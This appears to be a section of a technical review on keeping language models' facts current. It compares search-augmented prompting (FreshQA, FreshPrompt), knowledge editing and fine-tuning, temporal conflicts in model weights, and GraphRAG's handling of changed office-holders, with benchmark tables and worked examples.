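These early tests used encyclopedia questions, most of which have fixed answers. *FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023) introduced FreshQA, a set of 600 questions, 500 of them for testing, in four groups. Three groups have answers that change within a year or so (fast-changing), over several years (slow-changing), or almost never. The question about the institute's director would count as slow-changing. Questions in the fourth group rest on a false premise that the model has to point out, such as asking in which round Novak Djokovic lost at the 2022 Australian Open, where he was not allowed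 to play. The researchers update the answers regularly.

Their remedy, FreshPrompt, needs no training. A program sends the question word for word to Google and collects the results, including the answer box and related questions. It writes each result in a fixed format with source, date, title and text, sorts the results from oldest to newest, and puts the latest ones just before the question. A few worked examples at the top show the model how to find the most recent answer by reasoning from such a list. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in April 2023, under strict marking that rejects any response containing a false or outdated statement.

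| Question type | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 + FreshPrompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4 + FreshPrompt | Google result alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-changing | 4.0 | 46.4 | 12.0 | 59.2 | 32.0 |
| Slow-changing | 15.2 | 60.8 | 4.0 | 77.6 | 46.4 |
| Never-changing | 58.7 | 80.2 | 64.3 | 94.4 | 68.3 |
| False premise | 25.8 | 36.3 | 33.9 | 71.0 | 11.3 |
| All | 26.0 | 56.0 | 28.6 | 75.6 | 39.6 |

The largest gain, 74 points for GPT-4, came on slow-changing facts. GPT-4 with FreshPrompt also did much better than Google's answer box or top result, so the model improved on them by reading and comparing several results.

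Vu and colleagues concluded that both the number and the order of search results matter, but number had a much larger effect in their tests. GPT-4 scored 61.4 per cent with one result, 70.6 with five, 75.6 with ten and 77.6 with fifteen. When they gave it only the text of each result, it scored 74.8 with the newest last, 74.0 with Google's top result last, and 72.4 in random order. The gap between the best and worst order is 12 questions out of 500. Printing the source and date beside each result added less than a point.

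Two more recent studies report FreshQA results, but they used different questions and marking. *Decoupling Search from Reasoning* (Aboah Boateng, MacDonald and colleagues, 2026) tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on 500 questions, with lenient marking based only on the main answer. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used only the 49 questions whose answers change quickly and need several steps of reasoning, and set the models to high reasoning effort.

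| Model | Questions | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 500 | 45.8% | 62.8% |
| GPT-4o | 500 | 60.0% | 74.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 500 | 52.6% | 75.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 500 | 62.6% | 75.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 hard | 42.9% | 79.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49 hard | 57.1% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49 hard | 69.4% | 85.7% |

Under lenient marking, the 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 46.4 per cent without search and 77.8 with FreshPrompt. The 2025 models scored higher without search, but with search they did no better than GPT-4 had two years earlier. The questions and graders had changed, so this isn't an exact comparison, but it suggests that a lack of up-to-date documents stopped being the only obstacle quite early. Of the 2026 models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 score higher, on harder questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro is level with the 2025 models. GPT-5.4's 69.4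 per cent without search is partly explained by its training data, which runs to August 2025, since all 49 questions refer to 2025 or earlier.

Very small models gain much less from search on current facts. *Search From the Start* (2026) pre-trained a model with 1.4 billion weights to issue search queries. On an April 2026 version of FreshQA, it scored 26.4 per cent, compared with 10.2 per cent for an ordinary model of the same size, but on fast-changing questions they scored only 9.1 and 5.3 per cent.

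### When the model runs the search

REALM, RAG and FreshPrompt search for every question, using the question itself as the query. Many current assistants instead give the model a search tool and let it choose whether to search, what to type, which results to open and when to stop. To find the institute's director, a model might search for "institute director", find two pages that disagree, search again for "institute new director 2026", and open the staff page before answering.

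Hu and colleagues tested models with one tool that returns search results and another that opens a page. With both tools, GPT-5.4 used about 41,000 input tokens per question, compared with about 100 when it answered from its weights. Aboah Boateng and colleagues put the fee for built-in search at $10 to $35 per thousand questions, before the cost of running the model. An operator with many users therefore has a reason to limit how often the model searches.

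Written instructions partly determine when a model searches. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), researchers extracted the part of GPT-4.1 mini's system prompt that governs search. It tells the model to search for facts that change often, for costly decisions such as travel and large purchases, and for obscure facts it is likely to get wrong. It also tells the model to search whenever it would otherwise refuse because its knowledge might be out of date. That last rule applies only when the model doubts its knowledge, and Elbadry and colleagues found that models often give stale answers with high confidence. A model that is sure of B would not refuse, so a search about the institute would have to come from the other rules.

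Whether a model searches also depends on how well it can tell what it doesn't know. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) tested five commercial models on questions they could answer from their weights and on questions about news from 17 and 18 November 2025, after their training. A good model would search only for the news. The paper concluded that part of what looks like self-knowledge is a reaction to wording. If so, a model may search when asked "Who is the latest director?" but not when asked "Who directs the institute?"

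Searching every time isn't a safe default either. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) found in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* that search makes models more accurate on questions that have an answer, but less likely to decline questions that have none.

### Where the pipeline fails

The simplest failure is that the model does not search. Walters and colleagues cite a study by Kale in which four models searched on 88 to 94 per cent of the questions that required it. On the rest, a better index would not have helped. ChatGPT probably did not search when it denied the raid on Venezuela.

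The search may also miss the right passage, sometimes because of the query. Walters and colleagues gave a model the date, 8 August 2026, and asked whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March. The model searched PayPal's site for Chriss's name, received 18 results, opened none, and confirmed the claim, citing an old article on the site. Such a query is risky under BM25 because it raises the score of passages that contain the name. For example, a user might ask whether B is still director, and the model might put B's name in the query. If 30 of the institute's 1,000 chunks contain the name, it adds 3.49 to the score of each, so B's press release rises to 7.90. C's release stays at 4.41 unless it also mentions B.

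The search engine also matters. On the 49 FreshQA questions, GPT-5.4 scored 85.7 per cent with OpenAI's search, 67.3 with the commercial service Tavily and 63.3 with DuckDuckGo. The last two are below the 69.4 it scored without searching. A smaller open model, Qwen3.8-27B, improved with every search tool, probably because it had less correct knowledge that poor results could displace.

Finally, the model may have the right passage and still give the wrong answer. Hu and colleagues used reruns to separate these cases. They first checked whether the retrieved pages contained the evidence. Then they gave the model only the correct pages, and if it succeeded, they added the other pages back. On a wider set of 144 hard questions, 89 per cent of GPT-5.4's failures involved a fault after retrieval, and 28 per cent involved a poor query or poor results. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 100 and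 23 per cent. A failure can count in both categories. The samples are small (GPT-5.4 missed only 43 questions), and the researchers chose questions that need a lot of reasoning.

On simple questions, a more common fault may be that the model doesn't read far enough. Walters and colleagues found that models often answer from search snippets alone, the few lines of text shown under each link. Across seven set-ups working from the same saved results, 6.4 per cent of answers from snippets were stale, compared with 1.3 per cent when the model opened a page and cited it. Some of the difference arises because weaker models opened fewer pages. Stronger evidence comes from a separate test of Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google. It confirmed 14 of 50 outdated sports claims when it had to find the page among the results, and opened no page in any of the 14. When the researchers put the same page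 in the prompt, it confirmed none. Qwen3 8B still confirmed 8 of 49 with the page in the prompt, down from 16, so reading the page didn't always override what the model had learned in training.

### What a current date adds

Ouyang and colleagues put the current date in the prompt, gave each document's last-modified time, and told the model to prefer the most recent information. The date gives the model a reason to search and a year to put in the query. It also determines what "current" means. If the 2025 press release says that C "will take office on 1 September", the model can tell whether that has happened only if it knows the date.

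Giving a model the date helps little without documents. GPT-4 had the date in the 2023 test and still got only 4.0 per cent of slow-changing questions right under strict marking, partly because it hedged or declined to answer. Models given documents use dates to choose between them. When Hu and colleagues swapped the timestamps of correct and outdated pages and left the text alone, accuracy fell by 7.3 points. Using dates this way helps only if the timestamp reflects when the fact was true. If someone corrects a telephone number in 2026 on a staff page that still names B, the page will carry a later date than C's press release.

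## The view that the model itself must be updated

Retrieval does not change a model's weights, so a model that has just read about C's appointment still favours B in the next conversation. Some researchers therefore want to add new facts to the weights, where every answer could draw on them. In *Infinite-Parameter LLMs*, Hernández-Lobato (2026) criticises retrieval systems for re-reading the same text on every request and discarding it afterwards. He proposes a second, compact network that turns facts supplied during a conversation into adjustments to the main model's weights. He thinks this would spread the computation over many questions, free the context for other text and help the model generalise from the new facts. The paper specifies a test of these claims that compares the method with retrieval.

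Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* that a model with edited weights answers as fast as the original, while retrieval usually adds time for the search and the longer prompt. In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) found that retrieval from a store of half a million facts at most doubled the answering time. The delay affects every question that triggers a search, including those the model could have answered alone.

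Retrieval helps only when the system searches, and a model that is confident in an outdated answer may not search. If the current answer were in its weights, it would be right without searching.

Some questions need the new fact only as a step towards the answer. "Where did the institute's director study?" is a multi-hop question, one that combines two or more facts, and it doesn't mention C. Thede and colleagues tested such questions with a store of 506,035 question-answer pairs, built from changes to Wikidata between February and July 2024. The system fetched the two stored pairs closest to each question. It found both facts it needed only 10 per cent of the time, probably because the question leaves out the name that links them. Even with both facts in the context, the models did little better than they could have with the first one alone. A model that had learned about C could in principle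 connect the institute to C, and C to C's university, without a search.

### Three ways to change the weights

Continued pretraining resumes the original training on newer text, so every new page that names C raises C's probability a little. The model learned about B in the same way, and the process needs a lot of text and computing. The main objection is that the model can forget other facts, because the same weights encode many of them and the training objective doesn't protect those that the new pages don't mention. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites studies in which mixing in as little as one per cent of the original pretraining data helped to stabilise later training.

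Fine-tuning trains the model on a smaller, prepared set, often questions with their answers. Many developers use LoRA, which freezes the original weights W and trains a small addition:

W′ = W + PQ

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, P has 8 columns and Q has 8 rows, so together they hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4 per cent as many as W. Adding so few numbers limits how much the model's existing knowledge can change, but it doesn't prevent forgetting.

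Knowledge editing changes one fact at a time. The best-known method, ROME, treats a layer of the network as a store that returns a value for each key, as *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) explains. Let k be the list of numbers that reaches the layer when the model reads "the institute", and v the output that would make C the most probable name. ROME replaces W with

W′ = W + (v − Wk) · (M⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀM⁻¹k)

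where M records how the layer's inputs usually vary. Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v, so the edit takes hold for the institute. For any other input x, the output moves by s(x) · (v − Wk), with

s(x) = (kᵀM⁻¹x) / (kᵀM⁻¹k)

The value of s is 1 for the institute and close to 0 for most other inputs. If another institute has an s of 0.4, its output shifts 40 per cent as far, and the model may name C as its director too. The reverse problem arises with "Which institute does C direct?", where the subject is C. The key is therefore different, s is probably near 0, and the edit barely affects the answer.

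Later methods try to limit the damage from editing. MEMIT spreads many edits over several layers. AlphaEdit restricts weight changes to directions that should leave other facts unchanged, and WISE stores its edits in a separate copy of some weights.

### Edits that fade and edits that do not spread

Ren and colleagues scored edited models on four kinds of question. If the edit makes C the director, the model should name C when asked the edited question (reliability) and a reworded version (generalisation). It should answer unrelated questions as before (locality), and it should correctly answer questions that follow from the change, such as which institute C runs (portability). The table gives scores out of 100 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model with 8 billion weights. SCR is a simple retrieval method that does not change the weights.

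| Method | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3 | 3 | 15.5 | 4 |
| ROME, each edit on its own | 36 | 42 | 3 | 18 |
| ROME, all edits in turn | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AlphaEdit, each edit on its own | 43 | 24 | 13.5 | 9 |
| AlphaEdit, all edits in turn | 46 | 35 | 8 | 8 |
| SCR, all edits in turn | 90 | 90 | 15.5 | 45 |

By the paper's definition of locality, an unedited model should score 100, since its answers haven't changed. It scored 15.5, which suggests that the test counted correct answers to unrelated questions instead. If so, the model lost about half of its correct answers to unrelated questions after editing with AlphaEdit. The best weight edit reached only 18 on portability, and AlphaEdit, the only such method that held up over a long series of edits, stayed at 8.

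On an ordinary assistant model, Llama 3.1 8B, AlphaEdit scored higher on the edited questions (69) but no higher on portability (9). An edit could make the reasoning model produce the right next word, but as it went on reasoning it often returned to the outdated fact, and sometimes produced a false explanation to reconcile the two. Ren and colleagues also tested mathematical reasoning. Average accuracy dropped by less than three points after 10 edits with ROME, but was close to zero after 100. AlphaEdit caused almost no loss on this test.

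Their explanation concerns how a layer's outputs vary across ordinary text. Some directions vary a great deal and others hardly at all. If an edit moves the output by an amount c along a direction, its relative size is

R = √n · |c| / σ

where n is the number of text samples and σ measures the usual variation in that direction. In layer 30 of Llama 3.1 8B, σ is 4,922 for the strongest direction and 0.0000385 for the weakest. The same shift is therefore about 128 million times larger, relative to normal variation, in the weakest direction. Ren and colleagues don't claim that the weak directions carry meaning, and they call the theory a falsifiable hypothesis. The link between distortion and failure was strong for MEMIT, where the rank correlation between R and reliability was −0.96, but for AlphaEdit it was weak and not statistically significant.

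Thede and colleagues applied half a million real Wikidata changes, in eight batches, to five open models of about 7 to 8 billion weights. ROME and MEMIT ruined the models within a few hundred updates. WISE avoided a collapse, but its accuracy fell back to the pre-editing level over the first 10,000 updates. Ordinary LoRA fine-tuning did better than any of the specialised editors, working well for roughly the first 100,000 updates before declining, in places to below the starting level. Blending the LoRA weights from before and after each batch, with a blending factor of 0.25, slowed progress at first but kept it steady through all the updates.

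Retrieval beat all of these on everything except multi-hop questions, where it hardly improved on the original models. It answered 79 per cent of reworded questions and 66 per cent of questions put in the voice of a character, such as a pirate. However, the store held the test questions with their answers, so retrieval was easier than it would be with the institute's archive, where B's and C's press releases look much alike.

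According to *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), a test called QAEdit showed that edits that worked on the original prompt could fail when people asked natural questions, let the model write freely or made many edits in a row. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) notes that edited facts can also revert to the old ones. In experiments reported in *The Future of Facts*, models that had learned a changed fact through fine-tuning gave the new answer when asked, but could still accept both the new and the old answer as correct when asked to check them. For example, such a model could name C as the director and then agree with a user who said it was B.

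One recent result is more favourable to adding facts after training. Kim (2026), in *A Language Model Architecture Whose Initial Weights an LLM Can Write*, put 10,000 of Thede and colleagues' updates into a small model one after another, using an extra layer outside the trained network. The model answered 99.9 per cent of the updated questions and 97.4 per cent of their paraphrases, and left 98.2 per cent of unrelated answers unchanged. Fine-tuning and LoRA recalled at most 36.3 per cent of the updates. However, the layer holds its facts separately from the weights, so it is more like a retrieval store.

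### Training and retrieval on the same facts

In *EvoWiki*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2024) compared further training with retrieval on the same documents and questions. They used copies of Wikidata and Wikipedia from September 2021, January 2024 and May 2024 to sort facts about people into three kinds, treating January 2024 as the models' cutoff. Stable facts stayed the same throughout. Evolved facts were in place by September 2021 and later changed, as when one director replaces another. Uncharted facts appeared only after the cutoff. The dataset has 10,264 questions.

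For retrieval, the researchers split about 15,000 Wikipedia articles into 256-token chunks and fetched the 15 chunks whose embeddings best matched each question. For fine-tuning, they had Llama write question-answer pairs from the source text. The table gives the percentage of questions Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly, with single-fact questions before the slash and multi-hop questions after it. In the last two rows, the model received the one sentence that contains the answer.

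| Method | Stable | Evolved | Uncharted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights alone | 31.6 / 22.2 | 7.0 / 14.0 | 10.8 / 17.9 |
| Fine-tuned | 37.0 / 24.4 | 8.5 / 17.3 | 15.2 / 20.6 |
| Retrieval | 77.9 / 19.4 | 49.0 / 17.9 | 72.7 / 21.4 |
| Fine-tuned, with retrieval | 82.9 / 24.0 | 57.2 / 20.2 | 78.9 / 24.8 |
| Correct sentence supplied | 86.9 / 56.4 | 75.2 / 60.3 | 83.5 / 51.3 |
| Fine-tuned, correct sentence supplied | 92.1 / 60.2 | 80.8 / 62.9 | 89.3 / 55.1 |

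In single-fact questions, retrieval raised accuracy on evolved facts by 42 points, while fine-tuning raised it by less than two. Evolved facts were the hardest kind for every method. When Tang and colleagues also accepted outdated answers as correct, the fine-tuned model's score on evolved facts rose from 8.5 to 28.1 per cent, so about a fifth of its answers were outdated, slightly more than before fine-tuning. Training on current articles had therefore made the old answers at least as easy to produce as the new ones, perhaps because a person's Wikipedia page still mentions earlier posts. Continued pretraining on the articles gave a similar result, with 8.8 per cent correct on evolved facts.

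Combining fine-tuning with retrieval gave the best practical result, adding 8.2 points to retrieval's score on evolved facts and 2 to 5 points on multi-hop questions. Tang and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned model can fall back on its own improved knowledge when the search returns nothing useful. That may be true of multi-hop questions, where retrieval alone did worse on stable facts than the model did from its weights, but it can't explain most of the gain on single facts. Fine-tuning on its own raised the score on evolved facts by only 1.6 points, yet it added 5.6 points when the correct sentence was in the prompt. It seems mainly to have taught the model to read a passage and give a short answer in the expected form.

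### Facts in the order they happened

A model's weights need to hold an institute's past directors as well as its current one, since people also ask who was in charge in 2018. *RAG or Learning?* tests whether each method can absorb a series of changes and keep the earlier facts. The benchmark has 513 dated facts from January 2024 to October 2025, on topics such as company leadership, football transfers and economic policy. Each topic has roughly 10 to 20 subjects, and each subject changes about three to seven times. The models all had cutoffs before 2024. The table gives the percentage of exact matches for Llama 3.1 8B, with the number of questions in each heading.

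| Method | Facts before 2024 (111) | One dated fact (513) | Several dates (218) | Several subjects (59) | General questions (817) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 46 | 11 | 1 | 2 | 46 |
| ROME | 11 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 45 |
| MEMIT | 25 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 43 |
| WISE | 47 | 11 | 2 | 2 | 47 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 35 | 71 | 4 | 10 | 40 |
| Plain retrieval | 11 | 80 | 40 | 17 | 45 |
| Retrieval with repeated searches | 6 | 65 | 47 | 32 | 48 |

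ROME and MEMIT made the model worse at recalling the facts they were meant to add, and WISE had almost no effect. In one example, the researchers gave WISE five successive changes in who was the world's richest person during 2024, then asked about each date. The model answered Elon Musk every time and was right twice. Each edit had replaced the one before, much as an edit for C would erase the record of B's term as well as correct it.

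LoRA came within ten points of plain retrieval on single facts, the best result for any method that changes the weights in these comparisons. But the single-fact questions come straight from the facts it trained on. When a question asked for everyone who had held a position during a year, LoRA scored 4 per cent and retrieval 40. It had learned the separate facts but could not combine them, much as edited models fail on portability. The gap on questions about several subjects is weaker evidence, because there were only 59 questions, and the scores of 10 and 17 per cent represent six and ten correct answers.

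Retrieval's poor score on facts from before 2024 is weak evidence against retrieval itself, because the index held nothing that old and the prompt told the model to answer only from the retrieved facts, even if it knew the answer. The paper's own system, Chronos, which arranges retrieved facts by date, first prompts the model to recall what it knows from the period in question. With GPT-4o, Chronos scored 64 per cent on the older facts, but 6 per cent without that step. A system therefore does best when it takes old facts from the model's weights and new ones from the index. The index was also unusually clean, with one dated statement per change and no old pages that present a former office-holder as current.

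### Whether the new fact is missing at all

Retrieval, training and editing all assume that the newer fact isn't in the weights. If the change happened before the cutoff, though, the training data probably names both people. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, looked for cases where a model can produce the newer name but favours the older one. They call this parametric temporal conflict. For a question q, an old answer, a new answer and a date cue d, it requires that

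p(old | q) > p(new | q), and p(new | q, d) ≫ p(old | q, d)

The model must favour the old name when the question has no date, and clearly favour the new one when it has.

The researchers took 8,746 changes of office-holder from Wikidata, covering heads of state and government, chief executives, head coaches and chairpersons. Each change happened between 2010 and 2024, and the previous holder had served at least 180 days. For each change, they compared a question without a date, such as "Who is the director of the institute?", with a dated version, such as "As of 2023, who was the director of the institute?" The date always fell within the newer holder's term. To exclude names the model didn't know, they kept a record only if the model, given the dated question, assigned the newer name an average log-probability of at least −3 per token, equivalent to a probability of about 5 per cent per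 token. The four models are base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants.

| Model | Records that pass the filter | Conflict cases | Share of filtered records | Flipped by a date | Flipped by "most up-to-date" | Flipped by patching one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28% | 101 | 4.1% | 61% | 42% | 72% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 40% | 248 | 7.1% | 78% | 28% | 85% |
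| Mistral 7B | 65% | 481 | 8.5% | 79% | 15% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 596 | 10.3% | 81% | 19% | 82% |

Putting a date in front of the question, as in "In 2023: ...", made the newer name more probable than the older one in 61 to 81 per cent of the conflict cases. The researchers had selected these cases because a dated question changes the model's answer, so the figure mainly shows that the effect survives a change of wording. An instruction to give the most up-to-date fact, with no date, worked in only 15 to 42 per cent of cases, so a date from the right period is what helps.

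For the patching test, the researchers ran the model on the dated question and saved the hidden state at the last token of one layer. They then ran it on the undated question and substituted the saved state at the same place. At the best layer this flipped the answer in 72 to 85 per cent of cases, and several neighbouring layers worked nearly as well. These layers are in the upper part of the network, and in Llama they include the last one. The saved state may already contain most of the answer by then, so patching shows where the choice of name takes effect but not necessarily where the model makes it. In a more demanding test, the researchers pushed the hidden state in a single direction learned from the conflict cases. This flipped 29 to 62 per cent of them, but a random push of the same size flipped 18 to 31 per cent, so many of the preferences were evidently weak enough for almost any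 disturbance to reverse.

#### Why the older name might win

Hossain and colleagues suspect that older facts win because they appear more often in the training text. The arithmetic of training makes this plausible. If a phrase occurs many times and name i follows it nᵢ times, training pushes the probabilities towards the values that minimise

−Σ nᵢ ln pᵢ, which are pᵢ = nᵢ / Σ nⱼ

Suppose 600 sentences in the training data complete "the director of the institute is" with A and 400 complete it with B. A model that fitted this data perfectly would name A 60 per cent of the time. If 50 of those sentences begin with "In 2023" and 45 of the 50 name B, the same model would name B 90 per cent of the time when the prompt begins with "In 2023". The weights contain both names, and including the date makes the model's answers follow the sentences that begin with that date.

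The evidence is only indirect, since no one has counted the names in these models' training data. For the three larger models, conflict was most common for changes in 2020 and 2021, which would fit a newer holder with enough coverage to be known but not yet enough to outweigh the predecessor. Tang and colleagues found that fine-tuning taught Llama changed facts more easily when few people read the Wikipedia page concerned, perhaps because there was less old text to overcome. However, all four models favoured the older name in only 53 to 54 per cent of the 8,746 records, barely above chance. Including a date in the question does not always help either, as the models in Guan and colleagues' medical tests often failed to recall an older guideline even when given its year.

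#### What this means for retrieval

Hidden newer facts account for only a small part of the problem. The filtered conflict cases make up about 2 per cent of the records in which the smallest model favoured the older name, and 13 per cent of those in which Llama did. In most of the other records, the older name stayed ahead even when the question contained a date, or the model gave the newer name too little probability to pass the filter. The tests also compare only the probabilities of two given names. When the models wrote freely, no method consistently produced the newer name, so getting a model to favour it in these tests doesn't ensure a correct answer.

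A model with a 2024 cutoff that names a former holder of a position might switch to the 2023 holder if the question mentions 2023, but it has not learned of anyone who took over after the cutoff. Mentioning a date can therefore correct only errors such as the anachronisms that Elbadry and colleagues counted, where the holder had not changed since the cutoff.

A system could run fewer searches if it could identify the questions for which adding a date would correct the answer. Hossain and colleagues trained a detector to find them from the model's hidden states, but its AUROC on new subjects was close to chance, at 0.47 to 0.66. At their main setting, it caught 3 to 23 per cent of the conflicts. An operator can still add a date to every question, which costs almost nothing and left 93 to 98 per cent of the answers in a control group unchanged. But the operator can't tell from the model whether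 the resulting answer is current, so they still have to look it up.

The results may differ for the assistants people use, since none of the four models tested has more than 8 billion weights. The share of conflict cases rose from the smallest model to Llama, but the models also differ in maker and training data, so size may not explain the rise. A larger model trained on more text might hold more of the newer facts and leave more of them unused. It would still need to retrieve what happened after its cutoff.

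## The view that retrieval needs a graph: how GraphRAG works

A system can search every time and still fail because the answer is spread over many documents. Plain retrieval rates each passage against the question separately, which works when one passage holds the answer. But no single page in the institute's archive, for example, explains how its research changed under A, B and C. Supporters of GraphRAG therefore build a knowledge graph from the documents before anyone asks a question. Its nodes are entities, such as people and organisations, and its edges are the relations between them, so the graph connects facts from different documents when they concern the same entity.

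*From Local to Global* (Edge, Trinh and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind Microsoft GraphRAG, addresses questions about a whole collection, such as "What are the main themes in the dataset?" No passage resembles that question, so a search for similar passages returns a more or less arbitrary sample. *LightRAG* (Guo, Xia and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of how electric vehicles affect air quality and transport infrastructure, where plain retrieval may find pages on each subject but nothing that connects them. *From RAG to Memory* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on multi-hop questions, such as "Where did the institute's director study?" The answer may be in the director's CV, which might not mention the institute.

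### Building the graph

Microsoft GraphRAG first splits the documents into chunks, which in the 2024 tests were 600 tokens long and overlapped by 100 tokens. A language model reads each chunk, lists the entities and the relations between them, and writes a short description of each. It can also extract claims, which are factual statements about an entity, such as dates and events.

The same entity appears in many chunks, so a program merges the mentions. Entities with exactly the same name become one node, and the language model condenses all their descriptions into one. Mentions of the same relation become one edge, weighted by the number of mentions.

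The Leiden algorithm then divides the graph into communities, groups of nodes with many links among themselves and few to the rest. It divides each community again until no further division is possible, which produces a hierarchy. For the institute, one community might contain the director, the board and the main laboratories, and belong to a larger community that covers the city's research organisations.

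Finally, the language model writes a report on every community. For the smallest communities, the program starts with the edges whose two nodes have the most links in total. It adds the descriptions of each edge and its nodes to the prompt until the prompt is full, at 8,000 tokens in the tests. If a larger community's descriptions don't fit, the program replaces some of them with the shorter reports on the communities inside it.

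Edge and colleagues indexed about a million tokens of podcast transcripts in 281 minutes. The resulting graph had 8,564 nodes and 20,691 edges, with 34 community reports at the top level and 1,310 at the lowest.

### Searching the graph

Global search answers questions about the whole collection using only the community reports. The program shuffles the reports from one level and splits them into batches. For each batch, the model writes a partial answer and rates its helpfulness from 0 to 100. The program discards answers rated 0 and puts the rest into a new prompt, highest-rated first, and the model combines them into a final answer.

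Local search handles questions about particular entities, such as "Who directs the institute?" The system finds the entities whose descriptions best match the question, then follows their edges. According to *In-depth Analysis of Graph-based RAG in a Unified Framework* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2025), the system gives the model a mixture of entities, relations, community reports and original chunks.

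### What Microsoft tested

Edge and colleagues compared global search with plain retrieval on the podcasts and on news articles from 2013 to 2023. A language model wrote 125 questions for each collection that required understanding the whole collection. Another model read pairs of answers and picked the better one on several criteria, repeating each comparison five times.

The global methods beat plain retrieval on comprehensiveness in 72 to 83 per cent of comparisons for the podcasts and 72 to 80 per cent for the news articles. They also won on diversity of viewpoints, in 75 to 82 per cent of comparisons for the podcasts and 62 to 71 per cent for the news articles. Plain retrieval gave more direct answers throughout. On the news articles, answers from the graph contained 32 to 34 factual claims on average, compared with 25 for plain retrieval.

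The graph may explain little of this gain. One of the global methods applied the same batch-by-batch summarising to the original text, with no graph, and did almost as well. The best graph settings beat it on comprehensiveness in 57 per cent of podcast comparisons and 64 per cent of news comparisons, but the claim counts did not differ significantly. Most of the advantage over plain retrieval therefore came from reading the whole collection. The graph mainly reduced the number of tokens this took, since the top-level reports had less than 3 per cent as many as the full text.

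None of this measures whether an answer is up to date. The questions deliberately avoided specific facts, and there was no answer key, so the judge could reward a detailed answer that named a former office-holder. Microsoft's *LazyGraphRAG*, which announced a later design, describes plain retrieval as the stronger method for most "who", "what", "when" and "where" questions.

### B and C in one description

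Suppose Microsoft GraphRAG indexes three documents from the institute's archive and the model extracts the following.

| Document | Edge | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 press release | B – institute | B is the director of the institute |
| 2023 annual report | B – institute | B leads the institute and presents its results |
| 2025 press release | C – institute | C is the director of the institute |

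When the program merges the three documents' descriptions of the institute, the model may write "The institute is a research organisation whose directors include B and C." The sentence is true of the institute's history, but a reader can't tell from it who is in charge now. The merged description leaves out the dates of the two press releases.

The model can keep dates if a chunk includes them. In an invented example from Edge and colleagues, a passage reports that Quantum Systems bought NeoChip in 2016 and that NeoChip has now listed its shares. From this the model writes that Quantum Systems owned NeoChip from 2016 until the listing. But B's press release is from 2021 and can't include the end of B's term. If C's release mentions that C succeeds B, the model may describe B as the former director, but the program then merges that description with all the earlier descriptions of B as the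 director.

The community report can be worse, because the program adds the most prominent edges to the prompt first, scoring each edge by the total number of links its two nodes have. Suppose the institute's node has 200 links, B's has 30 after four years of interviews and conference programmes, and C's has four. The edge between B and the institute then scores 230, and the one between C and the institute scores 204. If the prompt has room for the first edge but not the second, the report will name B and leave C out, even if the model wrote the report after C's appointment.

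Extracting claims with dates would help, but Microsoft's library leaves this step off by default, according to a copy of its documentation hosted on Mintlify. In a GitHub discussion, a user asked whether the system removes the old relationship when a document reports that a service has moved from one team to another. The only substantial reply was that the library would need timestamps and a different way of merging.

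The problem also affects facts that aren't about office-holders. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Respecting Temporal-Causal Consistency*, use the example of Hermione Granger, who enforces the school rules early in *Harry Potter* and later breaks them. If a graph merges every mention of her into one node, a system will probably retrieve the description of her as a rule-enforcer even when the question is about the later chapters. Their design keeps each mention separate and links it to the event in which it occurs.

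### Why an update means rewriting reports

When C's press release arrives, the program doesn't need to reprocess the old documents, because it has stored the results of the earlier model calls. It extracts C from the new document and adds a node and some edges. Most of the computation comes afterwards, because new edges can change which nodes belong together.

Leiden looks for a division that scores well on a measure such as modularity, which compares the number of links inside communities with the number expected by chance. Putting a node i into community S changes the modularity by

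(1/m) · ( kᵢₛ − kᵢ · Kₛ / 2m )

where m is the number of edges in the graph, kᵢₛ is the number of links from i to S, kᵢ is the total number of links i has, and Kₛ is the sum of the links of all nodes already in S.

Suppose C was a professor before the appointment, with three links, all to a university community. The graph has 1,000 edges, and Kₛ is 60 for the university and 80 for the institute. The bracket is 3 − 3 × 60/2,000 = 2.91 for the university and −0.12 for the institute, so C belongs with the university. The new documents add four links between C and members of the institute's community. The bracket is now 2.79 for the university and 4 − 7 × 84/2,008 = 3.71 for the institute, so C changes communities. The reports on both communities are now out of date, along with any higher-level report based on them.

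Zhou and colleagues compared three kinds of index and found that the community index took the most tokens and time to build. Guo and colleagues, who developed the rival system LightRAG, estimated how many tokens it would take to update a community index for a collection of legal texts with 1,399 communities. If someone added a second collection of the same size, the system would have to write reports for about twice as many communities at some 5,000 tokens each, or roughly 14 million tokens in total. Doubling the collection is an extreme case. When the same team timed the insertion of five single documents, Microsoft GraphRAG took 11 to 16 minutes for each and LightRAG took 7 to 9.

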